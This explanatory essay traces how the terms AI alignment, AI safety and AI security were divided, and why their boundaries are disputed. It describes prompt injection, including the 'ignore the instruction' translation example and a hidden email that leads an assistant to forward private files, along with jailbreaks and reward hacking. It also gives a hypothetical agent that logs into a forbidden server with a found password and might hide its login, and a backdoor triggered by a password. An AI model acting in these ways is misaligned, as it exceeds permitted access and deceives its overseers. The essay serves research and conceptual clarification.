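# How AI alignment, AI safety and AI security were separated, and why the boundaries are disputed

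## What alignment, safety, security and prompt attacks mean

AI alignment, AI safety and AI security are three overlapping kinds of work on artificial intelligence. Alignment research tries to build AI systems that pursue the goals their operators intend. Safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Security research mainly tries to protect AI systems from attackers, though "AI security" can also refer to guarding AI companies against theft or to AI's effect on national security. Researchers, companies and governments roughly agree on these definitions, but they disagree about which problems belong under each name. They disagree most about text-only attacks, in which someone types or plants words that lead a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to do something its makers did not want.

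Safety, security and robustness overlap even in a careful glossary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science published by the British government, defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", so safety covers at least some deliberate harm. It defines security as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. Its definition of robustness includes withstanding malicious users who try to make a system act harmfully, so an attack on a chatbot could plausibly go under any of the three. It defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole, depending on the context.

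### The older engineering distinction

Engineers separated safety from security long before anyone applied the words to AI. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the traditional distinction. Safety work prevents harm that a system might do to its surroundings, and security work protects the system against malicious outsiders. In aviation, safety officials enforce standards in aircraft facilities and check that crews follow operating procedures, which makes accidents rarer and less damaging. Security officials screen passengers and cargo, reinforce cockpit doors and put air police on flights. The two jobs call for different experts, budgets and rules.

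Nuclear negotiators handled safety and security separately because the United States often found safety techniques easier to share with other countries. Explaining how a site is guarded can reveal weaknesses in its security. Sharing one and withholding the other required both sides to know which was which, but Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), as Qi and colleagues point out. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate term for each meaning in Chinese computer science. It uses a distinction from Bloomfield and Rushby, two analysts of AI safety frameworks, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system.

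That formula sorts problems by the direction of the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, sort them by intent instead, using a textbook example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the same number from whatever arrives and compares the two; if noise has garbled the message, they will usually differ. The checksum does not protect against Eve, an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, because Eve can compute a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Alice wants the message to arrive intact in both cases, but she needs a different tool against Eve because Eve, unlike noise, can adapt to the defence.

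The same contrast appears in how people measure success. Qi and colleagues explain that engineers can estimate the probabilities of accidents from past data and reduce the average loss. Engineers do this by choosing a model's settings *θ* to keep the expected value of *L*(*θ*, *x*) small, where *x* is an input drawn from ordinary use and *L* is the damage it leads to. Attackers choose their inputs, so security researchers try to reduce the *largest* value of *L*(*θ*, *x*) over every input an attacker could send. An attacker who knows about a fault may be able to trigger it every time, even if chance would trigger it only once in a million times. A safeguard can therefore work very well against accidents but be nearly worthless against attacks, and two honest evaluators can report opposite results about it.

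The test of direction and the test of intent rarely conflict in a way that matters at an airport, but they do with AI. If a malicious person uses a chatbot to hurt a stranger, there is an adversary, which suggests security, but the harm runs from the system into the world, which suggests safety. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules for AI agents, classifies rules by the source of the risk and notes that the wording of a rule therefore cannot settle whether it is a safety rule or a security rule. For example, a rule that an agent may not transfer money without a person's confirmation stops a thief who has hijacked the agent, but it also stops an agent that has merely misread an invoice.

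One way to settle the boundary between safety and security is to treat one field as part of the other. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats an attacker's threat as one type of hazard (anything with the potential to cause harm), so a safety assessment can often include a security assessment. The paper argues that the reverse does not work because the usual security methods are ill-suited to measuring the harms that AI systems cause. Many security researchers would instead treat safety as part of security.

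### Attacks that consist of text

Security work normally begins with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Without one, "this system is secure" has no definite meaning, because a model may resist a casual attacker but fail against one who has a month to work and a copy of its internals.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US standards agency NIST, describes altered images that made vision systems read stop signs as speed limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on such inputs. The guide covers only attacks, not failures that happen without an adversary,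 such as plain inaccuracy.

The altered input to a language model can be ordinary English. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. In a prompt injection, the model treats untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction. "Prompt attack" is a convenient name for both.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after Riley Goodside had drawn attention to the problem. Willison (2025), in the blog series *Prompt injection*, explains it with a translation app. The developer writes an instruction to translate English into French and pastes the user's text underneath. If that text tells the model to ignore the instruction and write a pirate poem in Spanish, the model writes the poem. The name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor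 to a website types database commands into a form. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, finds the comparison misleading in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, and gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV ordering a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Programmers fixed SQL injection by having the database keep commands and data separate. That fix isn't available for a language model, which receives both as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

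People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, which prompted Willison (2024) to write a post arguing that they differ. By Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection targets an application built on top of a model and requires that trusted and untrusted text be joined together. The NIST guide instead defines a jailbreak by its purpose, getting round restrictions on what the model may output, and a prompt injection by its mechanism, exploiting the mixture of trusted and untrusted text, so a single message can be both. It divides injections into direct ones, which the user types, and indirect ones, which arrive through a document or website that the attacker controls. Bengio and colleagues define jailbreaking but have no entry for prompt injection,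 even though OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, puts it at the top of its list for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes in its title that few incidents have been recorded.

### Three cases

Three simple cases show the disagreements more clearly than definitions do. In each case, it helps to ask who intended the harm, what was protected, and what failed.

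In case A, a user persuades a chatbot to give instructions that its developer has forbidden, say for making a nerve agent. If anyone intended harm, it was the user, who was also a legitimate customer using the system through its normal interface. But many people try this out of curiosity or for fun, so intent is often unclear, and Qi and colleagues concede that such users fall in a grey area between adversary and non-adversary. The safeguards were protecting the public, although one could equally say they were protecting the developer's rule. The failure was in the training that should have made the model refuse, and in any filter that should have caught the answer.

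Case B is based on Willison's example of an imaginary assistant named Marvin. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox. One message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the user's private files to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The attacker never had access to the assistant and only sent an email. The victim is the user, who did nothing wrong and whose files were supposed to stay confidential. The failure can be attributed to the model, which treated a stranger's instructions as its user's, or to the product's design, which allowed a program that reads mail from strangers to send files without asking.

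Case C has no attacker. A company asks an AI agent, meaning a system that uses tools and takes actions with little supervision, to finish a piece of software, and forbids it to access a certain server. The agent gets stuck, finds a password in an old file, logs in to the server and completes the task. To an administrator reading the server's logs, this would look much like a break-in, though nobody intended any harm. The rule protected both the server and the company's control over its agent. The training may have failed, since the agent put the task above the rule, and so may the access controls, since the agent should not have been able to find a working password for a forbidden server.

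Sorting by intent puts A and B together and leaves C on its own. Sorting by whether the company that runs the system wanted the result puts all three together. Sorting by whether someone who controls neither the model nor the conversation has got in from outside separates B from the other two. Each grouping is defensible, and each suggests a different team to call.

### Why the borders matter

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for the ways groups argue over what counts as their field. A group may expand into a neighbouring field, expel people whose work it does not consider genuine, or protect its autonomy from outsiders. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) found all three useful for understanding machine learning, where researchers with technical training can largely decide whose knowledge is legitimate.

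These arguments have practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), who favour a very broad definition of AI safety, write in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries shape, among other things, what its members read, who works with whom, how they judge research, who counts as an expert and whom politicians consult. The effects grow as the boundaries are built into journals, conferences, departments and funding bodies. Some direct testimony comes from the neighbouring boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said of a conference meant to bring the two communities together that "the safety groups have money and presence". One person's impression of one event is thin evidence, but it describes the kind of imbalance that Harding and Kirk-Giannini have in mind.

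Medical devices offer a firmer example of a problem missed because "safety" and "security" were treated separately. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but Qi and colleagues recount that in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to get them to consider cybersecurity. Congress followed with legislation in 2022. Qi and colleagues worry that the same could happen with AI. Academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming that the phrase covers attackers, while officials used to the older distinction write rules that leave attackers out. The classification may also affect who is liable for damage. US law is unsettled here, but a company that built no safeguards could be liable when its model causes damage, while a company whose reasonable safeguards were deliberately defeated by a user might not be, because the user's act could break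 the chain of causation.

There are five positions on these questions. Some researchers use "safety" for accidents and "alignment" for whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants, which mostly leaves attackers for others to deal with. Others hold that resisting attackers is part of AI safety, since a system that behaves well only until someone attacks it is not safe. Many security specialists regard prompt attacks as a security problem, to be handled with their own field's methods and assumptions. Others, including Harding and Kirk-Giannini, want AI safety to cover every harm from AI, biased decisions as much as catastrophes. And some governments now treat AI safety as a matter of national security and give the most weight to harms that hostile states, criminals and terrorists could cause.

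## The view that safety means accidents and alignment means intent

Researchers developed the narrow definitions of "safety" (preventing accidents) and "alignment" (trying to do what the operator wants) between 2015 and 2018, while turning general worries about advanced AI into problems people could work on. They still thought attackers mattered, and the first widely endorsed list of research topics had included security.

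### Security in the 2015 research priorities

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, circulated an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people signed it. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave examples of the research the letter called for and divided the technical part by how a system might fail. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means making sure those requirements are the right ones. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible can comply by dumping its dirt and picking it up again. Control means keeping people able to intervene once the system is running. Security means preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".

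Security was therefore one of four branches of the same subject. Most of the near-term examples came from ordinary computer security, such as the Heartbleed bug and the use of machine learning to detect intrusions. Russell and colleagues did not discuss inputs designed to fool a trained model. For the long term, they wrote that if nobody solved validity and control, engineers might need "containers" for AI systems that could misbehave if unconfined, and computer security would have to deal with attacks from "within" a system as well as from outsiders. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer list for the institute's grant applicants, has long-term security headings for software containment, tripwires and detecting an intent to deceive.

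Under this scheme, the hijacked email assistant in case B is plainly a security failure. The jailbreak in case A fits less well, because the person manipulating the chatbot is an authorised customer. The agent in case C, which logs in to a forbidden server to finish its task, could go under validity or control, or could count as an attack from within. Russell and colleagues also use the word "aligning", in quotation marks, for the difficulty of matching a powerful system's values to human ones, which they put under validity.

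### Safety as the prevention of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers a narrower subject, accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. In an accident, the designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system does something harmful and unexpected. The paper notes that public discussions often call the reduction of this risk "AI safety". Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one of them, Paul Christiano, later gave alignment its narrow definition.

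They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **The objective is wrong.** A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect). A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- **The objective is right but too expensive to check often.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the owner about every object. The authors called this problem scalable oversight.
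- **The objective is right but the learning goes badly.** The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

None of these five problems involves an adversary, and neither do their remedies. In preventing side effects, for example, the whole difficulty is stating what the designer wants. A designer might penalise a robot for any difference between the present state of the world and its initial state, but the robot would then resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's plan with the future if the robot did nothing. "Doing nothing" also has to be defined carefully, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

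Distributional shift comes closest to an attack. A model is trained on inputs from one distribution, *p*₀, and then used on inputs from another, *p*\*. Many methods assume that only the mix of inputs, *p*(*x*), has changed and that the right answer for each input, *p*(*y*|*x*), has not. Amodei and colleagues warned that nobody can test this assumption and that the model may fail silently if it is false. They suggested that a model should detect unfamiliar inputs and request human help. An attacker can make the problem harder by choosing the *p*\* that the model handles worst and by looking for unfamiliar inputs that the detector classifies as familiar.

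Amodei and colleagues dealt with attackers near the end of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in a section on related efforts that gives a line or two each to privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They did not rank these topics against accidents. They wrote that research on them had "both urgency and great promise", and they expected fruitful overlap. They headed the list "Related Problems in Safety", so a reader could reasonably conclude that security was a part of safety that this paper did not cover. But the paper's title encouraged readers to think that its five problems made up AI safety and that security was a neighbouring field.

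A footnote distinguishes attacks on a legitimate system, which it calls security, from attacks by a system that an adversary controls, which it calls abuse. Its example of the first is a criminal who tries to fool a face-recognition system, and its example of the second is a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" to break into a website. Case B is a security problem by this test, and case C is an accident. Case A is both security and abuse, since the user first defeats a legitimate chatbot and may then use its answer against other people. The footnote's criminal had to train a hacking system, and the paper gives no example of a customer who talks a company's general-purpose model into helping.

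The best argument for the narrow scope was that researchers could immediately begin experimenting on accidents in ordinary machine learning. Public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios could lead to needlessly speculative arguments. The scope also had some logic, because each of the five problems begins with something the designer did or failed to do. Including attackers would have required a threat model for each problem and a different set of tests.

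### From "control" to "alignment"

People who worried about much more capable systems had no settled name for their problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had written about "Friendly AI" since 2001. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used "the control problem". The word "alignment" entered public use late in 2014, and accounts of who proposed it conflict. In the online discussion *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested it to MIRI that year. Another participant in the discussion asked Russell about this at a public event, and Russell denied coining the name.

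MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's phrase "value alignment" because, Bensinger recalled, it did not want people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *AI alignment*, which Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in March 2015 and updated in January 2017, defines alignment broadly as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". That includes questions such as how quickly an AI might gain in capability. Yudkowsky chose the word to suggest pointing a rocket in the right direction. To him, "control problem" suggested that the rocket was already pointing the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. He also disliked "AI safety" because it suggested an extra that engineers could add later, and he noted that bridge building has no separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping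 bridges from falling down.

MIRI's own usage varied. Its first research agenda, in December 2014, called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In its 2016 agenda for machine learning, Taylor and colleagues wrote of aligning systems with "their designers' intentions", which is much narrower.

Christiano (2016) was meanwhile using the words differently, ordering the three terms from broadest to narrowest in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*. Control, the middle term, meant making sure that AI systems "don't competently pursue the wrong thing", according to a history of the vocabulary in *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*. Alignment, the narrowest, meant building systems that share human values.

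Christiano changed his terms after an email discussion in 2017. Bensinger wrote to about a dozen people who often used these words and proposed "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology, so he went along with the group. He later thought he had misunderstood part of what Bensinger intended. Bensinger later explained that he had meant only what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem. A principal-agent problem arises when one party relies on another whose aims may differ. Bostrom's first is between humans, such as a project's sponsors and its developers, and the second is between the humans and their AI.

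The word then came into wide use before people agreed on its meaning. By 2018 Christiano had renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment", according to *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*. Rohin Shah, a researcher in the field, began an alignment newsletter in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum opened that July. Wikipedia's editors adopted the term in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* appeared that October. The broad definition remained in use alongside the narrow one, and in February 2025 the *AI alignment* entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong still had Yudkowsky's wording.

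The change from "control" to "alignment" affected the border with security. The control problem is how to cope with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, and one way is to contain the AI in a secure box. Alignment, as Christiano came to use the word, means avoiding that difference in the first place, so it excludes containment, which had been a security topic in 2015.

Earlier, when he still used the word "control", Christiano argued that control problems and security problems were basically the same. He thought developers would probably first encounter the technical difficulties as security problems, because attackers would look for situations in which AI systems fail. A critic responded with the example of an AI that misbehaves only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders who did not know the password would have trouble triggering the misbehavior, so defending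 against them might never reveal the fault.

### What "trying" covers

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, used a narrow definition in which an AI *A* is aligned with an operator *H* if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared *A* to a human assistant who is doing their best but may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that *H* would mind it. Teaching the assistant more about the world or about *H* would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because the definition concerns motives.

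Suppose that *A* goes out to buy apples because it believes *H* likes them, but *H* prefers oranges. Christiano counted *A* as aligned because it is still trying to do "what *H* wants", whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of the phrase. On the *de re* reading, *A* would have to be trying to do the particular thing *H* wants, which is to buy oranges. An aligned *A* would also try to find out about *H*'s tastes, weighing the value of asking against the annoyance to *H* of being asked.

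Christiano excluded honest mistakes from his definition of alignment because he thought many of the problems a wider definition would bring in were much less urgent and would probably take entirely different techniques to solve. Shah developed the argument in a widely praised comment on the post. Shah argued that dividing the task of building a good AI into defining the right behaviour and obtaining it leaves hard and dangerous problems in both halves, while dividing it into motivation and competence puts most of the danger in motivation. An AI that is trying to help will make errors, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. Shah also expected that a well-motivated AI would readily see that it should help people understand their own values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime.

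Christiano used "AI safety" more broadly, to include making an AI competent enough to avoid particular kinds of catastrophic mistake. By his definitions, some of the accidents in *Concrete Problems* are therefore failures of alignment and others are failures of competence. A cleaning robot that switches off its camera to avoid seeing mess is not trying to do what its owner wants, but one that puts a wet mop in a socket because it knows nothing about electricity may well be. A robot that breaks a vase could be either kind of failure, depending on whether it knew that its owner would mind.

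Christiano was calling this narrow sense "intent alignment" by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast. He did not always use "alignment" in this sense. His call for funding proposals, *AI alignment topics*, defines alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests".

### The three cases under the narrow definition

In case A, the answer depends on who *H* is. If *H* is the user, a chatbot that supplies the nerve-agent recipe is doing what *H* wants, so the jailbreak is a success for alignment. If *H* is the developer, it matters why the chatbot answered. A model that took the request for harmless fiction resembles the assistant who bought apples, because it was trying to respect the developer's wishes and someone fooled it. A model that recognised the request as forbidden and answered anyway was not trying to respect those wishes, though its answer could be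 word for word the same.

In case B, *H* is clearly the user, but it is unclear whether the assistant was "trying" to serve the user. Perhaps it was, and mistook the hidden text for the user's instruction. That would be an error of competence, and the assistant would count as aligned. Or perhaps it never aimed to serve this user, and had only learned to carry out whatever instructions appear in its input. The two dispositions look identical when all the instructions come from the user. But the first assistant needs to get better at telling where an instruction comes from, while the second needs a different aim.

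Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise" on this point. Knowing what developers trained a system to do is not enough to tell what it is trying to do. He pointed out that evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are motivated to have as many descendants as possible. He thought "what *H* wants" was even more troublesome than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

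Case C is the most promising because no outsider is involved. The agent was misaligned if it knew that its company would object and logged in to the server anyway, but it made a mistake if it had lost track of the rule or sincerely judged that the company would rather have the software finished. A contrast that Christiano drew elsewhere suggests looking for signs of concealment. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone must know that its operator would object, because otherwise it would have no reason for secrecy. Likewise, an agent that deletes its login from the server's records gives better evidence of misalignment than one that mentions the login in its report. But an agent that hides nothing could still have known about the rule, so the login alone does not show whether the agent was misaligned.

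The definition therefore sorts failures by a fact about the system's internals that an investigator usually has to infer, which makes it awkward for classifying incidents. But Christiano meant it to identify a research problem, and a definition can be useful for that well before anyone can apply it to every case.

### The dispute over how wide alignment should be

The most persistent critic was Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had long written about the risks of advanced AI. Christiano's 2018 post grew out of an argument with him. Dai had asked about an AI that runs simulations so detailed that the people in them have experiences. The AI causes them terrible suffering because it does not realise that its user would care. Christiano called this a moral error by an aligned AI. Dai replied that many people would describe such an AI as trying to do something its user did not want. Some failures to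 learn a user's values must be so severe that "trying to do what *H* wants" no longer describes the system, but Dai could not tell where Christiano drew the line.

Dai offered a more formal alternative: an AI is *X*% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve *X*% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this measured performance on an unrealistic problem. An AI with unlimited computing power could work out its user's wishes in perfect detail, so the measure would reveal nothing about an AI that has to act on an imperfect understanding of them. He had no formal definition of his own, but he expected a precise one to be easier to find after more progress, which he thought mattered more in the meantime. Dai answered that it is hard to contribute to research without understanding its central term.

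Dai's second objection was that the narrow definition moved some problems Dai thought urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", which suggested that they mattered less. These problems included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Even using "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt to Dai like agreeing with Christiano's priorities.

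Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to promote or demote research, and said that he should not have written the sentence giving his two reasons, urgency and technique. He no longer treated it as obvious that alignment deserved higher priority than the problems he had left out. He still argued, more modestly, that these are different problems, that people can reasonably disagree about their importance, and that they can compare the problems only if each has a name. That argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show that the narrow problem should be called "alignment".

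Dai argued that MIRI had used the broad sense of "alignment" first and had reached more people with it. Readers who learned the word from MIRI would take optimism about "alignment" to mean optimism about solving far more than Christiano was attempting. Christiano replied that the broad sense covered almost everything. If alignment means whatever makes AI turn out well, it includes fundamental physics, since an AI that knows more physics is less likely to cause a catastrophe in an experiment. It also includes making AI more capable, whenever that improves the result. He added that nearly everything MIRI's researchers worked on in practice fitted the narrow sense. He suggested calling the broad problem "beneficial AI". Dai preferred to keep "alignment" broad and use Shah's term "motivation" for the narrow problem.

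Bensinger later gave an account of MIRI's position, though his colleague Nate Soares remembered it slightly differently. MIRI had wanted researchers to focus on getting good results from powerful AI by any technical means, including confining it and limiting its capabilities. It feared that a field defined by one route to that goal would neglect useful techniques because they did not count as "alignment". This objection applies directly to security, because a definition based on motives excludes work such as containment and monitoring.

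Much of the disagreement is about how often a well-meaning AI would cause a catastrophe. Christiano expected this to be rare, and so a much smaller problem than AI systems that work against their operators. Another participant, writing as zhukeepa, expected that an AI trying to do the right thing would cause a catastrophe by default. In 2018 neither could point to systems capable enough to test these predictions.

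Christiano listed possible failures and asked which ones others would count as alignment failures. In one, someone credibly threatens to blow up the world unless an AI hands something over, and the AI gives in, although its operators would on reflection call that a mistake. Zhukeepa had counted them all. Christiano counted none, because people would face these problems whether or not they built an AI, and would probably need different techniques to solve them. On Christiano's definition, an attacker can therefore blackmail an AI successfully even though the AI remains aligned.

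## The view that resisting attackers is part of AI safety

An AI system that is trying to do what its operator wants, and has none of the design faults listed in *Concrete Problems*, can still do great harm when somebody gives it the wrong input. From 2017, a growing number of safety researchers treated this problem as part of their field. They cared about attackers, but two of their three main arguments would hold even if nobody were malicious.

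### Adversarial examples enter safety research

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety", less than a year after *Concrete Problems* had put security on a list of related topics. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after some small, calculated changes to the image. The article argued that such examples show simple systems already failing to behave as their designers intended, although people usually think of AI safety as getting systems far more intelligent than humans to do so. That May, Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, described on the Future of Life Institute's website new attacks that might stop a self-driving car from recognising pedestrians.

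DeepMind formally included resistance to attackers in AI safety in September 2018. The first post on its safety blog, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, according to the announcement *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Roughly, specification means asking a system for the right thing, robustness means it keeps behaving well under disturbance or attack, and assurance means people can monitor and correct it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three categories in its introduction to AI safety, and another brief in the series covers adversarial examples.

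### Attacks as a way to find rare failures

Security researchers already judged systems by their worst-case performance. DeepMind (2019) wanted machine-learning developers to do the same, and described adversarial testing as a way to find bugs.

Suppose that a model makes a disastrous mistake on one input in ten million. A test on 100,000 typical inputs has about a 1% chance of catching it. If the model handles a hundred million requests a day, it will make the mistake about ten times daily. A tester who deliberately tries to break the model doesn't rely on chance, and may find the fault before release. The fault is equally worth fixing whether or not anyone would have exploited it.

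In early 2018, Christiano argued that powerful AI systems need good worst-case performance as well as good average performance, because they could quickly do irreversible damage. They must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs. One method he discussed was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause catastrophes and developers train the model on those inputs. He also explained that the search might miss some failures. If finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year-long search will find only about eight more failures than a day-long search, and the world may contain many that neither finds.

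The nonprofit Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a language task. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler traced the project to Christiano's division of the alignment problem into two parts, the difficulty of judging a system's outputs and the need to avoid catastrophes. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, the researchers trained a classifier to filter out text in which somebody gets injured, and built a tool to help human adversaries find injuries it missed. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by another safety nonprofit, cites this work as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of adversarial training.

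The argument is weaker for failures so rare that nobody would ever find them by accident. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If it misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them, it could receive a billion random inputs a second until the end of the universe without hitting a bad one, though an adversary who understood the program might find one. Inputs this rare matter only if something is searching for them, but Yudkowsky thought the danger came from any process that systematically selects for unusual outcomes, including but not limited to an intelligent adversary.

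### Training as a search for the judge's errors

Training a chatbot can be a process of this kind. People cannot grade every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers collect a sample of human ratings and train a second model, the judge, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to give answers the judge scores highly.

Suppose the judge scores answers correctly from 0 to 9, except that it gives a 10 to a worthless kind of answer that makes up one in 10,000. If developers check the judge against human raters on 1,000 random answers, they will find no errors about nine times out of ten, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. If the chatbot generates *n* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner will be worthless whenever at least one answer is of the bad kind, which has probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

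| Answers generated | Chance that the winner is worthless |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

If the judge's errors become ten times rarer, the chatbot needs ten times as many tries to find one. Training can be worse than this one-off selection because it makes winning answers more common in the next round. A kind of answer that began as one in 10,000 could become the chatbot's usual response. This can happen without anyone attacking the judge or the chatbot intending to cheat.

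In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues compared such errors to adversarial examples and concluded that researchers should make learned judges adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes. On this argument, alignment depends on adversarial robustness, at least for any method that trains one model to satisfy another.

How much safety depends on robustness varies with the alignment method. FAR.AI rated several methods by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper system and how much incentive it would have to do so. It rated training against a learned judge as high risk, because the training directly rewards a higher score from the judge. It rated imitating human examples as low to medium risk, because the system gains little by fooling anyone. Tools that only audit a finished model got the same rating, although there is some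 pressure to fool them if developers use the results to decide whether to change the training. These ratings were subjective, but FAR.AI also ran an experiment showing that great skill does not guarantee robustness. Its researchers used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to train an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo.

### The security mindset

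If the danger comes from optimisation, some lessons of computer security apply even to a system that nobody is attacking. Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier and contrasted it with "ordinary paranoia". An ordinary paranoid imagines attacks and blocks them one by one. To protect a file of passwords, they might hide the file, encrypt it, then hide the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. A programmer with security mindset tries not to rely on the file staying secret, and might have the computer store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is enough to check what a user types but does not reveal the password.

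The OpenAI post describes a defence with the same weakness as the hidden file. To work out how to alter an image, attackers usually use the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the image affect the output. Some defences hide the gradient, but the same altered images still fool the model, and an attacker can often find them by training a similar model and attacking that instead.

Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to reduce their assumptions in the same way. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power very quickly while running overnight, he answered that designers should not have to guess. They should build the system to suspend itself if it improves by more than a set amount, and to stay suspended until a programmer has checked it. A sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), discusses how much the mindset matters to people building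 a wholly new kind of system.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* likens designing an AI to designing a cryptographic system, which must defeat every attack open to an opponent. That is harder to achieve and to confirm than finding one bridge design that stands up. Similarly, predicting that a powerful AI will choose some action means claiming that every alternative scores lower by the AI's own standard, and people can easily miss an alternative. Marcus Hutter, who devised the theoretical agent AIXI, imagined that its creators would train it by controlling its reward signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. The entry concedes that the analogy with security is imperfect, since an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right.

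Rohin Shah gave that concession more weight. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* had argued that a badly built AI, unlike a badly built bridge, might look for its own weak points and hide them from its makers. Shah replied that security against a much more powerful opponent is so difficult that researchers should try not to create one. For example, they could use each generation of trustworthy AI to help design a slightly more capable one. Shah still wanted very low failure rates, because a random failure could produce an adversary. But until that happened, a detector for bad behaviour would not have to withstand an intelligent system working against it.

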